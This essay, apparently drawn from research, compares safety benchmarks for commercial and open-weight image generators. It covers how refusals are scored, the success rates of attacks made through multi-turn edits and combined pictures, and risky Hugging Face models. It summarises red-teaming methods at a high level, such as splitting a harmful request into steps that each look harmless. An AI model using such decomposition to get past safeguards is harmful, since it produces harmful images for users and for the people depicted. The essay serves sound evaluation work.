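Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested more familiar kinds of harm in January 2026. They ran Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 315 of the more toxic prompts from T2ISafety, through the developer interface. Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. Their definition counts a refusal as safe, and both systems refused about 21% of the prompts. If so, about 61% of the pictures that Nano Banana Pro actually made were unsafe, and about 76% of Seedream's. (The report's summary gives benchmark scores of 60% and 48% instead, without explaining the difference.)

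Disturbing scenes and violence were the hardest categories, with unsafe rates of up to 76% and 69%. Seedream and Nano Banana Pro both did better on intellectual property and public figures. Seedream refused more often, especially for sexual content, while Nano Banana Pro more often drew a toned-down version of what the prompt described.

The same report contains two more tests. One used prompts from two published attack methods, in three categories. The other used a private set of prompts based on China's rules for generative AI, which include a category for political subversion. Both tests counted a response as safe only if it was a safe picture, so refusals did not count. The table also gives each score with refusals counted as safe.

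| | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| T2ISafety prompts, refusals counted as safe | 52% | 40% |
| Stronger attack, as published | 54.0% | 19.7% |
| Stronger attack, refusals counted as safe | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Chinese rules, as published | 65.6% | 57.5% |
| Chinese rules, refusals counted as safe | 72.0% | 67.5% |

Counting refusals shrinks the gap between Seedream and Nano Banana Pro under attack from 34 percentage points to 11, and reverses their order for nudity and violence, two of the three categories. Seedream refused 58% of the attack prompts for nudity and produced a harmful picture for 12%, while Nano Banana Pro refused 2% and produced one for 25%. The rates of harmful pictures for violence were closer, at 19% for Seedream and 25% for Nano Banana Pro. Seedream's average is poor because 84% of the attack prompts for hate imagery worked, compared with 33% for Nano Banana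 Pro.

Ma and colleagues describe Seedream as much more fragile, which is a fair description of how it handled hate. It is less fair for nudity, because a score that treats an error message as equally bad as a harmful picture doesn't measure safety. Counting refusals as safe is also misleading, since a system that refused everything would get 100%. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems in their detailed results by reporting the refused, safe and unsafe shares separately.

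### Edits, combined pictures and conversations

All these prompts ask for a new picture in a single message. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) also tested requests in other forms. They wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures and adapted them to four tasks: drawing from text, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and making a series of edits over several turns. Because the intended picture is the same in each task, any difference in results should come mostly from the form of the request. For the last three tasks, the team tried to make each part of the request look harmless on its own.

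Three AI judges decided whether the result was unsafe. The table shows the attack success rate for some of the systems. The Gemini results come from the original Nano Banana model. A dash means the team did not test that task.

| | Text to image | Editing | Combining | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
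| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

GPT-5 and Gemini were generally less safe when pictures or several turns were involved, though Gemini was about equally safe when combining pictures. The three open-weight models showed the reverse pattern, probably because they are less capable. OmniGen2, for example, probably failed to follow a series of edits and so never produced the intended picture, rather than becoming safer as the edits went on. This accidental protection should disappear as open-weight models improve at editing.

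The commercial systems were much safer when they answered in text. GPT-5's rate was between 5.5% and 12.7% on the three text tasks. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote most of its refusals of text requests itself, while every refusal of a picture request came from checks around the model. This fits OpenAI's finding that such checks provide nearly all the protection against sexual pictures.

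The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same companies as two of the tested systems and might miss the same problems. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this risk, and their scores correlated at 0.96 with those of human raters.

### Models on Hugging Face

Most people who run an open-weight model choose from thousands of modified versions rather than the few famous releases that researchers test. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, tested more than 200 models from Hugging Face with three attacks. They found that counting every picture a detector flags greatly overstates the practical risk, because many flagged pictures no longer matched the request or were too distorted to be plausible. Their stricter measure counts only pictures that are unsafe, keep the meaning of the request and look credible.

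By that measure, many modified models kept a fair amount of safety even without added safeguards. The team also found a group of high-risk models and reported the worst cases to Hugging Face. Some of these models openly advertised sexual content, but others had harmless-looking descriptions, and only testing revealed the risk. Neither the original release's safety record nor the modified model's description is therefore a reliable guide for someone choosing a model.

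The stricter measure can miss harmful images. A distorted picture of a real person can still humiliate them, and a picture that doesn't match the request may be just as unpleasant for someone who didn't ask for anything harmful. The measure is better for testing whether attackers can get what they want than for testing what a children's app might display.

### Are more capable models riskier?

Zhang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with T2I-RiskyPrompt and concluded that more capable models tend to carry greater risks. The table lists the models from least to most capable, following a ranking by HiDream's developers, who rated their own model the most capable. Each figure is the percentage of prompts that produced at least one risky picture in two attempts.

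| | All 14 subcategories | Explicit pornography | Drug crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0 | 97.6 | 74.1 |
| PixArt | 77.4 | 20.8 | 82.9 |
| SDXL | 82.0 | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| FLUX | 88.9 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| CogView4 | 88.1 | 76.0 | 98.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 98.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| HiDream | 90.3 | 78.1 | 99.4 |

Across eight models, the rank correlation between capability and risk is high, at 0.81. It is 0.90 for drug crimes but only 0.10 for explicit pornography, where the oldest and weakest model has the highest rate.

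Zhang and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to how well each model follows instructions. A drug scene needs small, recognisable objects, a theft needs people in the right relation to each other, and a logo often needs correct spelling. Early models fail at these whether or not the subject is harmful. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw a naked body, so better drawing could add little, and the developer's handling of nudity mattered more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers built something into the weights to suppress nudity, because explicit prompts gave oddly tame pictures. Training data with little nudity would have the same effect.

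The correlation has other possible explanations. T2I-RiskyPrompt's clear, preselected prompts favour models that follow instructions well, and the ranking changes on I2P's vaguer prompts. The judge may add to the effect because it checks for particular objects, which more capable models draw more recognisably. Newer models tend to be more capable, but they also tend to have larger training sets and reflect the filtering practices of their year. A sample of eight models, three of them from the Stable Diffusion series, is too small to separate these influences.

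FVH-Bench found a rank correlation of 0.96 between how well a generator's pictures matched their prompts and how fully they realised the harmful purpose. This is weaker support than it seems, because the same judges gave both scores to the same pictures, and a picture that matches a prompt asking for something harmful is almost bound to be harmful. The generators that matched prompts best also refused somewhat more often (a rank correlation of about 0.6), though refusals were rare for all of them.

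*UniSAFE* reports a correlation of 0.53 between four models' drawing ability and their attack success rates on image tasks, but this figure matches the correlation for drawing from text alone. The correlation is −0.28 when calculated from the averages over all image tasks, which the paper lists beside the ability scores. Four models are too few to support either number. Lee and colleagues also compared two generations of one model, Show-o. The attack success rate for drawing from text rose from 60.6% to 65.8% in the newer version, but that version was built on a different language model, so greater ability is only one possible cause.

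More capable image generators don't always produce harmful pictures more often. Before any filtering, 6.7% of pictures from the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 22.0% from the less capable standard mode. A developer can use a model's better understanding of a request to steer it towards a safe picture. The evidence does support the claim that a more capable generator can produce more kinds of harmful picture when nothing stops it. How often it does so in use depends on its training and the checks around it.

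### How 1% and near-total compliance can both be true

GPT Image 2 is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. In OpenAI's September test, 1.64% of the prompts sent to it led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have missed. In FVH-Bench, it refused 5.38% of harmful requests, and its pictures scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for achieving the harmful purpose. Both tests' results could be correct.

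Tests use different prompts, and an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of prompt. Suppose a company's test has 3,000 prompts, 30 of which ask for forged documents, and the system produces all 30 forgeries but makes no other mistake. Its failure rate is 1% on that test but would be 100% on a benchmark that consists only of forgery requests.

The definitions of harm differ as well. OpenAI's grader checks whether a picture breaks the company's policy. The judges in FVH-Bench see the picture, the prompt, and a note on the harmful function and the kind of risk. A convincing receipt might pass a policy check and still get the top score from judges shown the fraudulent request.

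Tests of the same image model may also use different products. A request typed into ChatGPT goes through a language model that can decline or soften it, while a request a developer sends directly to the image model may go through fewer checks. For example, DALL·E 3 refused far more of the harmless OVERT prompts on the web than through the developer interface.

The same test result can give several correct failure rates, depending on the denominator. In the standard-mode test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 27 rule-breaking pictures got past both checks. That is 3.9% of the 685 rule-breaking pictures and 0.9% of all 3,112 pictures. If the checks blocked only rule-breaking pictures, it is 1.1% of the 2,454 pictures that a user would have seen.

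These differences make the two results compatible, but they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards handle forged documents well. Wrongdoing had the highest failure rate of any category on the 2.5 card, and FVH-Bench suggests that a test with more such requests would find more failures. Sending the FVH-Bench prompts through ChatGPT and having both sets of judges score the results would show how much of the gap comes from the prompts, the definition and the route used to send the prompts.

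### What two scores must share

Before anyone uses two scores to say that one generator is safer than another, the tests behind them should share:

- the way the testers reached each system, including the safety settings, with the exact version on record;
- the prompts, or at least the method of collecting and selecting them;
- the written definition of harm;
- the number of pictures per prompt and the rule for counting a failure;
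- the judge, with error rates measured on each system's pictures;
- the denominator, including what happens to refusals and technical failures.

OpenAI's comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.5 meets most of these conditions, so it is better evidence of progress than the 1.09% is of general safety. Even a sound comparison may not hold for a different kind of test. OpenAI's card gives GPT-Image-2.5-Flare a slightly lower failure rate than version 2.0, but EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that the security company White Circle found Flare easier to attack than GPT Image 2. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a research engineer at the company, told reporters in October that the field has no agreed minimum standards for measuring such weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026).
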